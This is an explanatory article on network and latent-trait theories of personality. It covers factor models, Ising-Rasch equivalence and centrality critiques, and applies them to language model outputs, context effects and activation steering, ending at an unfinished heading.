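# Network models of personality applied to language model behavior

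## Traits, questionnaires and language models

Network models of personality are psychological theories that describe a trait such as extraversion as a cluster of thoughts, feelings and behaviors that reinforce one another, with no hidden trait causing them. The older and more common view is that one hidden trait produces the whole cluster. Psychologists developed both accounts for humans, but the same question applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their behaviors also tend to go together, and what a model has already written in a conversation affects what it writes next.

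### Traits and their scores

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a textbook chapter, gives three criteria. The tendency has to show in different situations, so someone who is talkative at home is usually talkative at work. It also has to persist over the years, and people have to differ in it, so walking on two feet is not a trait. Traits come in degrees. Most people score somewhere in the middle on extraversion, and "introvert" and "extravert" mark the ends of the scale.

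The most widely used list of traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (care, order, hard work), extraversion (talkativeness and sociability), agreeableness (good nature, readiness to go along with others) and neuroticism (frequent worry, anger or sadness). The list grew out of almost 18,000 words describing people, which the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected from a dictionary in 1936. They assumed that ordinary language has a word for every difference in personality that matters. Many of these words overlap. For example, people who call themselves friendly mostly call themselves sociable too, so one dimension can represent both. Researchers reduced the words to five such dimensions with the help of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved variables behind many correlated measurements.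 People's scores on the five dimensions are only weakly correlated with each other.

In 1968 Walter Mischel challenged the idea that traits this broad exist, arguing that behavior is much less consistent across situations than trait psychologists supposed. For example, a child who cheats on tests may follow every rule in a game and never lie to a parent, which makes it unclear what a general trait of honesty would be. A long dispute followed over how much of behavior comes from the person and how much from the situation (Noba).

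Psychologists usually measure the five traits by asking people to describe themselves. One questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, has fifty short statements, ten for each trait. It scores neuroticism in reverse, as "emotional stability", and calls openness "intellect/imagination". Respondents rate each statement on a five-step scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

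Under IPIP scoring rules, a statement that expresses the trait earns from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", and a statement that expresses its opposite is scored in reverse. For agreeableness, a respondent gets 4 points for rating "Sympathize with others' feelings" moderately accurate, 5 for rating "Insult people" very inaccurate, and 2 for rating "Feel little concern for others" moderately accurate. The trait score is the sum over all ten statements, so it ranges from 10 to 50.

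The questionnaire mixes the ten statements for each trait with the other forty, and alternates statements for and against the trait, so that people pay attention to each one instead of ticking the same box down the page. According to IPIP, the order of the items otherwise generally matters little. That finding is about people and may not hold for a language model that has all of its earlier answers in its input.

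### The trait as a cause of the answers

A sum of ten ratings is only arithmetic. The standard reading adds a claim about the world: the person has a certain amount of agreeableness, and this amount moves the answers as temperature moves a thermometer. Ten thermometers in one room show nearly the same reading although none of them affects another. A latent trait is an unobserved variable that, on this reading, causes a set of behaviors or questionnaire answers. In the simplest factor model the answer to item *i* is

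x_i = λ_i · θ + ε_i

where θ is the person's level of the trait, λ_i (the "loading") is how strongly the item responds to it, and ε_i is everything else that affects that one answer. If θ goes up by one unit, the expected answer goes up by λ_i. *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* classes this as a common cause model, since the latent variable acts as a cause of every answer.

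A common cause is one thing that produces several others, which then correlate without affecting each other. In a 2012 paper on personality networks, Cramer and colleagues used the example of storks and newborns. Villages with more storks have more newborns because larger villages have both more roofs for storks to nest on and more families.

Suppose half of all villages are small and half are large. Among the small villages, one in five has many storks and one in five has many births, with no link between the two. Among the large villages, four in five have many storks and four in five have many births, again with no link. Across all villages, half have many storks and half have many births, so a quarter would have both if the two were unrelated. Instead, 34 percent have both (the average of 4 percent of the small villages and 64 percent of the large ones). This correlation comes entirely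 from combining villages of different sizes.

Applied to questionnaires, this is the assumption of local independence: answers are statistically independent once the latent trait is held fixed. In symbols,

P(x_1, …, x_n | θ) = P(x_1 | θ) · … · P(x_n | θ)

So among people with exactly the same agreeableness, those who admit to insulting people should be as likely as the rest to say they sympathize with others' feelings. If one answer or habit directly changed another, the equation would generally fail.

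Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that anyone who uses a latent variable model seriously has to treat the latent trait as real. In their example, dominance causes a person to agree with "I would make a good military leader", whereas socioeconomic status summarizes income, education and neighborhood, so a raise in salary raises it. Researchers nearly always pair trait questionnaires with the model that suits dominance. A good score on a questionnaire does not settle whether traits cause the answers, like dominance, or summarize them, like status.

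Borsboom and colleagues also warned that the standard model explains differences between people but has "virtually nothing to say about characteristics of individuals". Suppose a test model gives John, who is well below average in intelligence, a 0.70 probability of solving an easy sum. This could mean that John would succeed in 70 percent of attempts, or that 70 percent of people at his level always succeed and the other 30 percent always fail. A test that many people take once cannot distinguish between these possibilities. That would require testing John repeatedly and wiping his memory between attempts. Evidence that agreeable answers go together across a population is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside one person or one conversation.

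### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, express the step as a conditional probability. In slightly different notation:

P(next token | context) = f(context; w)

The context is all the text the model conditions on at that moment, *w* is the model's weights, and *f* is the computation that turns the two into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws a token according to these probabilities (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the context and runs the computation again. The input for the fiftieth token of a reply therefore includes the forty-nine tokens before it.

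The same thing happens from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over between requests by itself. The programmer therefore sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes to avoid resending it. OpenAI likewise tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next request. The Anthropic guide adds that programmers can write an earlier reply themselves, label it as the model's, and have the model continue from there.

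This accumulation has exceptions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's interface drops that reasoning from earlier turns, according to *Context windows*, its documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, whereas OpenAI lets some models keep it. Long conversations can also outgrow the maximum context, which for Anthropic's leading models is up to a million tokens. The application then replaces the history with a summary, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, so a blunt remark from the beginning can affect later replies only through what the summary keeps of it.

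A neural network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Training algorithms adjust them when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Personality networks also have weighted connections, but those run between behaviors, and the shared vocabulary is a coincidence. In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then gives this general predictor the manner of a particular product. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one character, the helpful "AI Assistant". An ordinary conversation afterwards does not change the weights.

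This makes John's otherwise impossible experiment easy to run. Anyone with access to a model can put the same question to the same weights a thousand times, each with an empty context, and observe how much the answers vary when none can influence another.

A language model computes internal activations, layer by layer, as it processes a text, and uses them to predict the next token. These activations are numbers that depend on both the model's weights and the context. Researchers can change a model's behavior by retraining the weights, editing the context, or intervening on the activations directly. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to raise or lower a behavior. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that steering requires no change to the weights.

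Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tried steering with the Big Five. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, fill in the fifty-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character five trait scores and a description in its own words. Then they gave the model these descriptions together with general questions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find, for each trait, the direction that best predicted the score. Steering follows a one-line rule:

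h ← h + α · r

Here *h* is the activation at a given layer, *r* is the direction for the trait and α sets the strength, with a negative value pushing toward the opposite end. In the test, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the best-performing direction, raising α moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. When α was above about 0.4 or below about −0.4, the output became gibberish.

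Then Frising and Balcells put a description of an extraverted person into the prompt, and steering no longer had any observable effect. The choices stayed extraverted whatever the value of α. Steering also had little effect on open-ended answers, though the researchers had no good measure for these and judged them by inspection. A few lines of context can therefore outweigh steering, at least for this model and these directions. It is unclear whether the description acts on each answer separately or sets some trait-like quantity that steering failed to reach. It is also unclear whether the five traits have five separate directions. Frising and Balcells found theirs nearly at right angles to one another, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the Big Five directions depended on each other.

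### One blunt answer and the next

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and it bluntly replies that the poem is bad. The user shows it another poem and gets another blunt reply. Both replies would count as low in agreeableness. Why did the second resemble the first?

The first answer was in the context when the model computed the second, so it may have made a blunt reply more likely. A network theory requires this kind of causal influence between behaviors.

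Both answers may instead have come from one source. Post-training may have made the model blunt with everybody. The user may have begun by asking for brutal honesty, a request that stays in the context for both poems. Or the model may have adopted the character of a harsh critic early on, which led to both verdicts. Research on models' internal activations offers a tentative candidate for such a source. Lu and colleagues compared the activations of Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, as it played many roles. One of the main directions of difference had caregivers and counselors at one end and hackers and spies at the other, and they tentatively interpreted it as running from empathetic to blunt. If the model's position along a direction like this produced both answers, it would be their common cause, as village size is in the stork example.

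Local independence states the disagreement exactly. Write S for the proposed source. If S is the whole explanation, then with S held fixed the first answer makes no difference to the second:

P(second blunt | first blunt, S) = P(second blunt | S)

If the first answer has an influence of its own, the left side is larger. Researchers can begin to test this in a language model by replacing the first answer with a gentle one while keeping the weights and the user's words the same. A gentler second answer would show that the first one mattered, but not how, because a blunt first answer may establish the harsh critic character, which then produces the second answer.

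## The network theory of personality

One behavior can influence another directly, as when one blunt answer makes the next more likely. In *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) proposed that the parts of human personality tend to occur together because of direct influences like this. On the standard view, people who like parties also tend to like people because extraversion causes both. The paper's subtitle, "You can't like parties if you don't like people", gives a simpler reason.

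### Components and connections

A component is a single thought, feeling or behavior with its own causes and effects. "I enjoy parties" and "I like going to parties" would probably count as one component, because whatever changes one changes the other. Liking parties and liking people are separate components, because someone who goes deaf in one ear may stop enjoying loud parties but still like people as much as before.

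Researchers usually use questionnaire items to represent components, but many items do this poorly. In *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, a commentary on the theory, Wilt, Condon and colleagues noted that most items mix feelings, behaviors and thoughts. For example, "feel anxious" is fairly pure, but "feel anxious when interacting with other people" combines a feeling with a social situation. They also wanted to add desires to the list of components, since people differ in what they want as well as in how they feel, act and think.

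Cramer and colleagues allow connections between components for causal, homeostatic or logical reasons. Lashing out in anger, for example, may cause people to feel sad afterwards. In a homeostatic connection, two components belong to one self-regulating system. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) gives the example of appetite and sleep. Both interact with the biological clock, so disturbing one is likely to disturb the other, although the clock could also be considered a common cause. The connection in the parties example is at least partly logical, because a party consists of people.

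By Borsboom's definition, component A has a causal connection to component B if an outside intervention that changes A would change the probabilities of B's possible states. The definition does not specify whether the influence travels through the body, a person's reasoning or other people's reactions.

Connections can also link characteristics that questionnaires assign to different traits. Mottus and Allerhand (2018), in *Why do traits come together?*, suggest that keeping promises (conscientiousness) may lead others to see a person as cooperative (agreeableness). Going to concerts and museums (openness) may help someone make friends (extraversion). Measures of these pairs of traits typically correlate above 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for two measures of the same trait. Trait theorists need to explain this overlap, which is expected if personality is a network.

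Cramer and colleagues compare a trait to a flock of birds. An observer can measure a flock's size and direction, but the flock is not a separate thing that makes the birds fly together. Similarly, an extraversion score summarizes how active a person's sociable components are on average. It describes the person accurately but does not refer to a cause of their sociability.

The "equilibrium" of the title is a stable state, a pattern that returns after a small disturbance, and it explains why such averages last. People choose surroundings that suit them, and those surroundings encourage the behavior that led to the choice. Mottus and Allerhand add that time is limited. A gregarious person who spends most evenings with friends has fewer left for practicing an instrument or working late, so activity in one part of the network reduces activity elsewhere. If that person spends a quiet week at home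 with the flu, the same friends call afterward and the old pattern returns.

### A network of three components

Cramer and colleagues used a simulation of three components to show how lasting differences between people could arise without a trait. Each component is either active (1) or inactive (0), and its chance of being active depends on which of its neighbors were active one step earlier:

P(x_i = 1 at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t−1)))

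Here w_ij is the weight of the connection from component *j* to component *i*. The sum adds the weights from all active neighbors, and the logistic function turns this total into a probability between 0 and 1. Because of the minus sign, an active neighbor with a positive weight raises the probability.

Let the components be liking people, enjoying parties and starting conversations, each connected to the other two. Anna's connections all have a weight of 0.5, and Ben's all have a weight of 2. If Ben currently likes people and enjoys parties, the sum for starting conversations is 4, so the probability that he starts them is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 percent. The table gives the other cases and the long-run averages if all three components update together at every step.

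| | Anna (weights of 0.5) | Ben (weights of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being active with no active neighbor | 50% | 50% |
| Chance with one active neighbor | 62% | 88% |
| Chance with two active neighbors | 73% | 98% |
| Share of time a component is active | 65% | 98% |
| Share of time all three are active at once | 29% | 93% |
| Share of time a component is active if another is kept inactive | 57% | 81% |

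Even if Anna and Ben both start with nothing active, after a few steps Ben is almost always sociable, while Anna is sociable about two thirds of the time. Anna may well be more sociable than Ben on a single day. Over a year, a questionnaire about what people usually do would consistently rate Ben as more extraverted, although the formula has no term for extraversion.

One could object that the strength of the whole network is itself a trait, because this single number separates Ben, whose connections are all strong, from Anna and raises all three components at once. The last row of the table shows how the network account still differs from the latent-trait account. If something keeps Ben from enjoying parties, the other two components fall from 98 to 81 percent, whereas on the latent-trait account they would not fall at all. Mottus and Allerhand compare behaviors under that account to umbrellas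 and Wellington boots, which indicate rain but do not influence it.

Under the simple rule, a person with no negative weights can't be sociable less than half the time. Network models usually add a threshold for each component, which replaces the exponent with b_i − Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t−1). With a threshold of 2, a component without active neighbors is active only 12 percent of the time, so the model can represent introverts. But if a person's thresholds are all high, they raise the same suspicion as Ben's weights, and the theory needs an explanation of where these numbers come from.

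Mottus and Allerhand write the idea in a more general form, with a list of scores **y** for a person and a table of weights **W**:

**y**_t = **y**_{t−1} **W**

The diagonal of **W** contains each characteristic's influence on its own next value, and the other entries contain the influences between characteristics. If the diagonal is all ones and the rest is zero, the personality never changes. Under a linear rule, values can easily grow without limit. If two characteristics each keep their own value and add a tenth of the other's at every step, they grow more than a hundredfold in fifty steps. Real characteristics need limits or opposing influences, and the logistic function sets a limit by keeping every probability below 1.

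### The evidence offered in 2012

Cramer and colleagues used 500 students' answers to the NEO-PI, a 240-item Big Five questionnaire, to draw a network of the correlations between items. Wilt and colleagues noticed that neuroticism items appeared closely related to conscientiousness items in this network, and extraversion items to agreeableness items. Factor analyses usually group the traits differently, placing extraversion with openness, and agreeableness and conscientiousness with emotional stability. Wilt and colleagues saw this difference as a natural way to test the network approach against the factor-analytic one.

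A five-factor model fitted the students' answers badly, which counts against a strict version of trait theory. Mottus and Allerhand also cite findings against this version. Items often correlate with several of the five traits at once, and answers remain correlated after statistical control for the trait they are supposed to measure, so local independence fails. But a trait theorist can explain the leftover correlations by adding narrower traits below the broad ones, such as gregariousness below extraversion. This makes the theory more complex but not wrong. The bad fit for five factors also doesn't show that a network fits well, because a graph with a separate line for every correlation can reproduce any set of answers.

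Correlations between students also cannot show that one component affects another within a single student. To study change within individuals, Cramer and colleagues used repeated self-reports from four people. These reports can show whether a change in one component comes before a change in another, and they allow a separate network for each person. Four people are enough to illustrate the method but far too few to show how most personalities work.

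Mottus and Allerhand describe a later, larger study of this kind, in which Epskamp and colleagues analyzed 17 characteristics from the domains of neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, along with physical exercise, using several reports a day from each person. They estimated three networks: one for influences from one report to the next, one for associations within the same report, and one for differences between people's averages. In all three, the characteristics clustered by Big Five trait. One would expect this if direct influences help create the traits, though shared influences outside the network could also contribute.

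The results for exercise show why the distinction between the networks matters. People who felt more energetic on average exercised more, and people felt more energetic than usual around the time they exercised. By the next report after exercising, however, they felt less energetic than usual. A study that compared only people's averages would have found the positive association and missed the lower energy afterward.

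The last piece of evidence in the 2012 paper was genetic. If genes act on a trait such as neuroticism, a variant that affects one of its items should affect the others too, in proportion to their loadings, whereas if items are separate components, each can have its own genetic influences. Cramer and colleagues looked for such associations in 1,625 people, a sample so small for this purpose that a common genetic cause would often look like separate ones. Even a variant that explained 0.1 percent of the differences in an item, which would be a lot for a single variant, would have only about a one in four chance of reaching the usual 5 percent significance level. If such a variant affected two items equally and the errors were independent, the test would detect its effect on exactly one of them 37 percent of the time and on both only 6 percent of the time.

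A further weakness is that genes can also contribute to ε_i, the item-specific term in the factor model, so a genetic association with a single item is compatible with either theory.

Stronger genetic arguments have appeared since. Mottus and Allerhand report that single items are often heritable even after researchers remove the variance the items share with the Big Five, and that random collections of items are about as heritable as real trait scores. Components can also share genetic influences without sharing an underlying trait. Some variants raise the risk of lung cancer because they make people more likely to smoke, and a component could pass on genetic influences to its neighbors in the same way. These findings remove an argument for traits but do not establish any particular connection between components.

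### From intelligence to mental disorders

The idea that correlated things may support each other had already been worked out for intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all the others, and psychologists have long explained this by a general ability that causes every score. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues published an alternative, the mutualism model. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species that benefit each other grow together:

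dx_i/dt = a_i · x_i · (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i · Σ_j M_ij · x_i · x_j / K_i

In this equation x_i is the level of one ability, a_i its rate of growth and K_i the level it would reach by itself. M_ij is the help it gets from ability *j*, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from written arithmetic problems. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij · x_j

The more the other abilities have grown, the further an ability ends up above its own limit. If two abilities have unrelated limits K that vary equally between people, and each helps the other grow with strength M = 0.2, the adult abilities will correlate at 0.38, although no general factor caused both. Without mutual help, the correlation would be zero.

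In 2010, van der Maas, Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues applied network ideas to mental disorders, particularly to explain why people so often have two disorders at once. The 2012 paper applied the same ideas to personality. In 2017, Borsboom set out the network theory of disorders in general form, with symptoms as the components.

Medicine often explains symptoms by a common cause. A lung tumor can make a person cough up blood and feel short of breath, and removing the tumor removes both symptoms. Psychiatrists have looked for similar causes of depression and anxiety with little success. Borsboom's explanation is that most disorders have no such cause. In his account, symptoms can reinforce each other. People who believe that others can read their minds become suspicious and avoid company, and so they meet nobody who might talk them out of the belief.

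Borsboom sets out the theory in five principles. First, mental disorders consist of interactions between components of a network. Second, these components are the symptoms listed in diagnostic manuals. Third, the connections between symptoms are direct and causal. Fourth, some groups of symptoms are more tightly connected than others, which is why they appear together often enough that psychiatrists have named them. Fifth, in a strongly connected network, symptoms can sustain each other after the event that triggered them is over, which is called hysteresis.

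The fourth principle also explains why disorders overlap. A person with post-traumatic stress may sleep badly, and insomnia leads to fatigue and poor concentration, which are also symptoms of depression. On this view, better tests are unlikely to eliminate the overlap.

Borsboom uses the term "external field" for anything that affects the symptoms without being one of them. This includes events such as the death of a partner, but also processes inside the body. Inflammation, which can cause fatigue, is external because the network has no component for it.

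A weakly connected network can produce severe symptoms while the pressure lasts. Borsboom's example is normal grief, which may look exactly like major depression but fades in time because the symptoms do not sustain each other. In this theory, a mentally healthy person can therefore have symptoms, and a person without symptoms may still be vulnerable. Treatment can change a symptom directly, remove something from the external field, or weaken a connection. A therapist treating the person who fears mind readers might leave the belief alone at first and help them go out in spite of it.

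Borsboom calls the 2017 theory very simple by design and doubts that it covers everything. It suits disorders with a fairly clear beginning, such as panic disorder or depression. It is less obviously suited to disorders that develop slowly over years, and he names autism and personality disorders among these. This makes it a problem to apply the theory back to personality, since ordinary traits also develop slowly and seldom have a triggering event.

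### What the critics answered

The *European Journal of Personality* published commentaries alongside the 2012 paper. In one of them, *The Utility of Network Analysis for Personality Psychology*, Schimmack and Gere (2012) objected to comparing neuroticism to a flock of birds. They preferred to compare it to the change of seasons, which makes individual birds flock together. A disposition would then be a real force, separate from the behavior it causes.

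Cramer and colleagues titled their response *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?*, where "mereological" refers to the relation between parts and a whole. The title contrasts a thermometer reading, which is an effect of temperature, with a bird, which is part of a flock. If going to parties is part of being extraverted, extraversion cannot also cause it. Both sides may have a point, since the season explains why birds gather in autumn, and their reactions to their neighbors explain why they all turn left at the same moment.

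Wilt and colleagues looked to the nervous system for common causes of feelings and behavior. They agreed that a statistical factor is not necessarily a cause, but thought that Cramer and colleagues had skipped the biology between genes and questionnaire items. Theorists such as Hans Eysenck and Jeffrey Gray had proposed brain systems that affect many feelings and behaviors at once. Young children and animals also show regular patterns of emotion and behavior, which biological factors may explain.

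Network theorists can place such systems in the external field. This keeps the theory consistent but concedes much of the case for common causes, because a brain system that acts on ten components is a common cause of all ten whether it lies inside or outside the network. Mottus and Allerhand accept this. They see no need to rule out latent traits in advance, and they describe a framework in which traits, genes and other people all influence a network of characteristics. Their framework can accommodate nearly any finding about personality, which makes it hard to refute. It becomes testable only once someone specifies how much of a correlation is due to direct influence.

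Trait theorists such as Robert McCrae and Paul Costa also argue from the regularity of the traits themselves. As Mottus and Allerhand summarize it, people who know the same person tend to agree about that person's traits, people's rank order on a trait stays fairly stable over the years, and genetic differences account for about 40 percent of the variation. But individual items have these properties too, even after controlling for the trait, so a sum of separate components would also have them. Similarly, socioeconomic status predicts a great deal but does not cause the income and education it summarizes.

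The same five traits also turn up in many cultures, which is harder for network theory to explain. If clusters of behavior reflected local habits, they should differ from place to place. Mottus and Allerhand consider this one of the most compelling arguments for underlying traits, with some reservations. The five traits replicate best when researchers translate an existing questionnaire. When researchers start afresh in each culture, the traits replicate less well, and some find two, three or six dimensions to be more robust. A network theorist could add that some connections are probably universal too, such as the one between liking people and liking parties, since parties everywhere consist of people.

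McCrae and Costa themselves acknowledge that "trait psychology is a limited guide" to the processes behind a person's flow of behavior. Mottus and Allerhand likewise acknowledge that in 2018 the network account of personality had little empirical support, and that even the methods for obtaining such support were underdeveloped.

### Pictures of correlations and central components

Part of the dispute was about statistics. Schimmack and Gere pointed out that a network graph describes correlations and cannot test a causal theory. They also found it unclear what it means for a component of personality to be activated. They recommended structural equation modeling, in which researchers state their causal assumptions in advance, correct for measurement error and check how well the model fits the data. Wilt and colleagues also regretted that there was not yet a quantitative test of network models.

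Methods have since improved. Researchers now usually draw partial correlations, which show how strongly two items go together when all other items in the network stay fixed, and use procedures that set the weakest ones to zero. Schimmack wrote in 2019 that he had so far seen only "pretty pictures of item clusters". Robinaugh, Hoekstra and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful in *The network approach to psychopathology*, but their review of 363 articles from the first decade of research on symptom networks ends with a call for robust findings and for formal theories that explain them. The three-component simulation is a small example of such a theory because, unlike a graph of correlations, it makes a definite prediction about what happens when something keeps one component inactive.

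The most popular use of these graphs has been to find central components. One measure of centrality adds up the strengths of all of a component's connections. Closeness centrality depends on how short the paths are from a component to all the others, and betweenness centrality on how many of the shortest paths between other components run through it. Cramer and colleagues proposed that activating a central component makes its neighbors more likely to become active, which would make it a good place for a therapist to start. However, Mottus and Allerhand note that a central component may also be the hardest to change, because so many others pull it back toward its previous state.

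Schimmack and Gere replied that an item can be central because it affects its neighbors or because they affect it. Life satisfaction, for example, may result from low neuroticism and high extraversion. A common cause creates a worse problem. Suppose one trait causes three answers, with loadings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the answers don't influence each other. The first answer then correlates at 0.40 with each of the others, which correlate with each other at 0.25. A network analysis controls for the third answer when it relates any two, which gives partial correlations of 0.34 between the first answer and each of the others, and 0.11 between those two. The first answer therefore appears most central only because it has the highest loading.

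All three connections remain because holding one imperfect measure of a trait fixed does not hold the trait itself fixed. The connection strengths add up to 0.68 for the first answer and 0.45 for each of the others, so the first looks central. But it is only the best measure of the trait, and changing it would not change the other answers. Borsboom argues for direct connections partly because many pairs of symptoms remain associated after controlling for all the others. He calls this evidence indirect, and the calculation weakens it further by showing that a common cause would also produce these associations.

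Michael Hallquist, Aidan Wright and Peter Molenaar confirmed the problem in simulations with latent variables, published in 2019. The summed strength of a symptom's connections often gave no more information than its factor loading. Closeness and betweenness were misleading when symptoms from two clusters correlated for reasons outside the network. Fabian Dablander and Max Hinne simulated systems in which the variables did influence each other, and most measures of centrality were still only weakly related to how much a variable affected the rest.

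## Why a network and a latent trait can fit the same data

Answers to a questionnaire may all be caused by one latent trait, or they may influence each other directly as a network, and either process can produce data that looks like the other's. For yes/no questions the match can be exact, because every network of a certain kind has a corresponding latent-trait model that gives each possible set of answers the same probability. A researcher who has only the answers then cannot tell the two apart, however many people filled in the questionnaire.

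### Two models for yes/no answers

The network model comes from physics. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising, after whom it is named, studied it further. It describes particles that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors, as in a magnet. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, apply it to symptoms and test answers. Each item gets the value x_i = +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the probability of a whole set of answers is

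P(x_1, …, x_n) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ_i τ_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} w_ij x_i x_j)

The second sum covers every pair of items. The product x_i x_j is +1 if the two answers agree and −1 if they differ, so a positive weight w_ij makes agreement more likely. τ_i is the item's own tendency toward "yes" or "no", apart from the influence of other items. Psychologists call it a threshold, although here a higher value makes "yes" more likely. Z adds up the exponential over all 2^n sets of answers, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

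This formula gives the long-run frequency of each set of answers if the items update one at a time by a logistic rule much like the one in the simulation of Anna and Ben. It requires each connection to be equally strong in both directions, which may not be true of people. For example, lashing out may make people sad without sadness making them lash out.

The latent-trait model is one that Georg Rasch published in 1960 for ability tests:

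P(x_i = +1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ + τ_i)))

Here θ is the person's level of the trait, and τ_i describes how easily the item gets a "yes". By local independence, the probability of a set of answers at a given θ is the product of the separate probabilities. Averaging over a population in which θ has the distribution f(θ) gives

P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ P(x_1 | θ) · … · P(x_n | θ) · f(θ) dθ

Only θ links one answer to another in this formula.

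### From the network to the trait

Suppose that every pair of items in the network has the same positive weight w. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, show how to rewrite this network as a Rasch model. Let s be the total of all the x_i. Its square contains every pair twice, plus n terms x_i² that each equal 1:

s² = n + 2 · Σ_{i<j} x_i x_j

The pairwise part of the exponent is therefore (w/2) · s² minus a constant, and the constant disappears into Z.

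The next step is a trick that the mathematician Mark Kac used in a lecture on physics. The exponential of a square equals an integral over a new variable. If φ_w is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance w, then

exp(w · s²/2) = ∫ exp(s · θ) · φ_w(θ) dθ

The square on the left makes the answers depend on each other. On the right, s is not squared, so exp(s · θ) is the product of exp(x_1θ), exp(x_2θ) and so on, with one answer in each factor. The answers are therefore independent once θ is fixed, and θ is a hidden variable that the network did not have.

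What remains is to turn each factor into a proper probability. Including the threshold, the factor for item *i* is exp(x_i(θ + τ_i)). Dividing it by the sum of its values for "yes" and "no",

c_i(θ) = exp(θ + τ_i) + exp(−θ − τ_i),

gives exactly the Rasch formula. To leave the total unchanged, one has to multiply by the same c_i elsewhere, and they go into the distribution of the trait:

f(θ) = (1/Z′) · φ_w(θ) · c_1(θ) · … · c_n(θ)

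Z′ is Z with the constant from the first step absorbed.

The factors c_i grow as θ moves away from zero, which shifts probability away from the center. The hidden variable is therefore not normally distributed in the population, although psychologists usually assume that traits are. With all thresholds at zero, f has one peak if n · w is at most 1 and two peaks if it is larger. A network with strong connections or many items therefore looks like a population of two groups, one that answers "yes" to most items and one that answers "no" to most.

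The equivalence also holds for unequal or negative weights, but then one latent trait is usually not enough. The pairwise sum splits into several squares, and Kac's integral turns each into a separate trait.

### Forcing one answer

Take three items with no thresholds and a weight of 0.5 for each pair. If all three answers agree, the exponent is 1.5. If one differs from the other two, it is −0.5. This gives the following probabilities:

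| Answers | Number of such sets | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 2 | 35.6% |
| One different from the other two | 6 | 4.8% |

Items 1 and 2 agree in both unanimous sets and in two of the mixed ones, which together make up 81 percent. Since "yes" and "no" are equally common, a person who says "yes" to item 1 has a 0.81 chance of saying "yes" to item 2. The correlation between the items is 0.81 − 0.19, or about 0.62.

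In the matching latent-trait model, f has two peaks, near θ = 1.29 and θ = −1.29. People at the upper peak say "yes" to each item with probability 0.93, and people at the lower peak with probability 0.07. Someone who said "yes" to item 1 is probably near the upper peak, so they will probably say "yes" to item 2 as well. Averaged over the population, the chance of a "yes" to item 2 given a "yes" to item 1 is again 0.81, and the correlation is again 0.62.

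The two models agree on every observed answer, but they make different predictions if an experimenter forces item 1 to "yes", keeps it there and changes nothing else. If the network is causal, item 1 pushes both other items toward "yes", and item 2 is "yes" 81 percent of the time. If a latent trait causes the answers, forcing item 1 doesn't change anyone's θ. People from both peaks now have a "yes" on item 1, so item 2 is "yes" for half of them.

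*Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) describes such an experiment for insomnia and feelings of worthlessness. Relieving the insomnia should change those feelings only if insomnia affects them, directly or through other symptoms. The treatment has to act on sleep alone, because both accounts would predict a change if it also improved people's mood.

The two models also make different predictions about removing a component. If item 3 no longer exists, for example because someone has moved to a village without parties, the correlation between the other two items should fall from 0.62 to 0.46 under the causal network but stay the same under the latent-trait model. Epskamp and colleagues add that strengthening the connections could create tipping points in a network, where a minor annoyance sets off a depression that would otherwise have taken a bereavement to trigger.

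Marsman and colleagues point out that the figure of 0.81 for a forced answer follows only if the connections are causal, because the Ising formula itself only describes how often answers occur together. Physics gives reason to believe the connections are causal in magnets, but in psychology that reason has to come from experiments or from knowledge of people. They also limit the comparison to traits that receive no feedback from behavior. If going to parties makes someone more extraverted, and extraversion makes them start more conversations, then forcing them to go to parties leads to more conversations on the trait account as well as the network account. The same ambiguity arises in a language model, where a forced answer may change the character that the model infers from its context.

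Kruis and Maris also give a third explanation, in which the same correlations come from how people are selected for the study, and the items neither influence each other nor share a cause. Suppose the three answers are independent coin tosses in the whole population, but a study includes everyone whose answers all agree and only 13.5 percent of the others. Within the study, the items correlate at 0.62, with exactly the probabilities in the table. A collection of chatbot conversations could have this problem if users mainly shared the ones in which the chatbot was rude throughout or charming throughout.

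### What the answers alone can rule out

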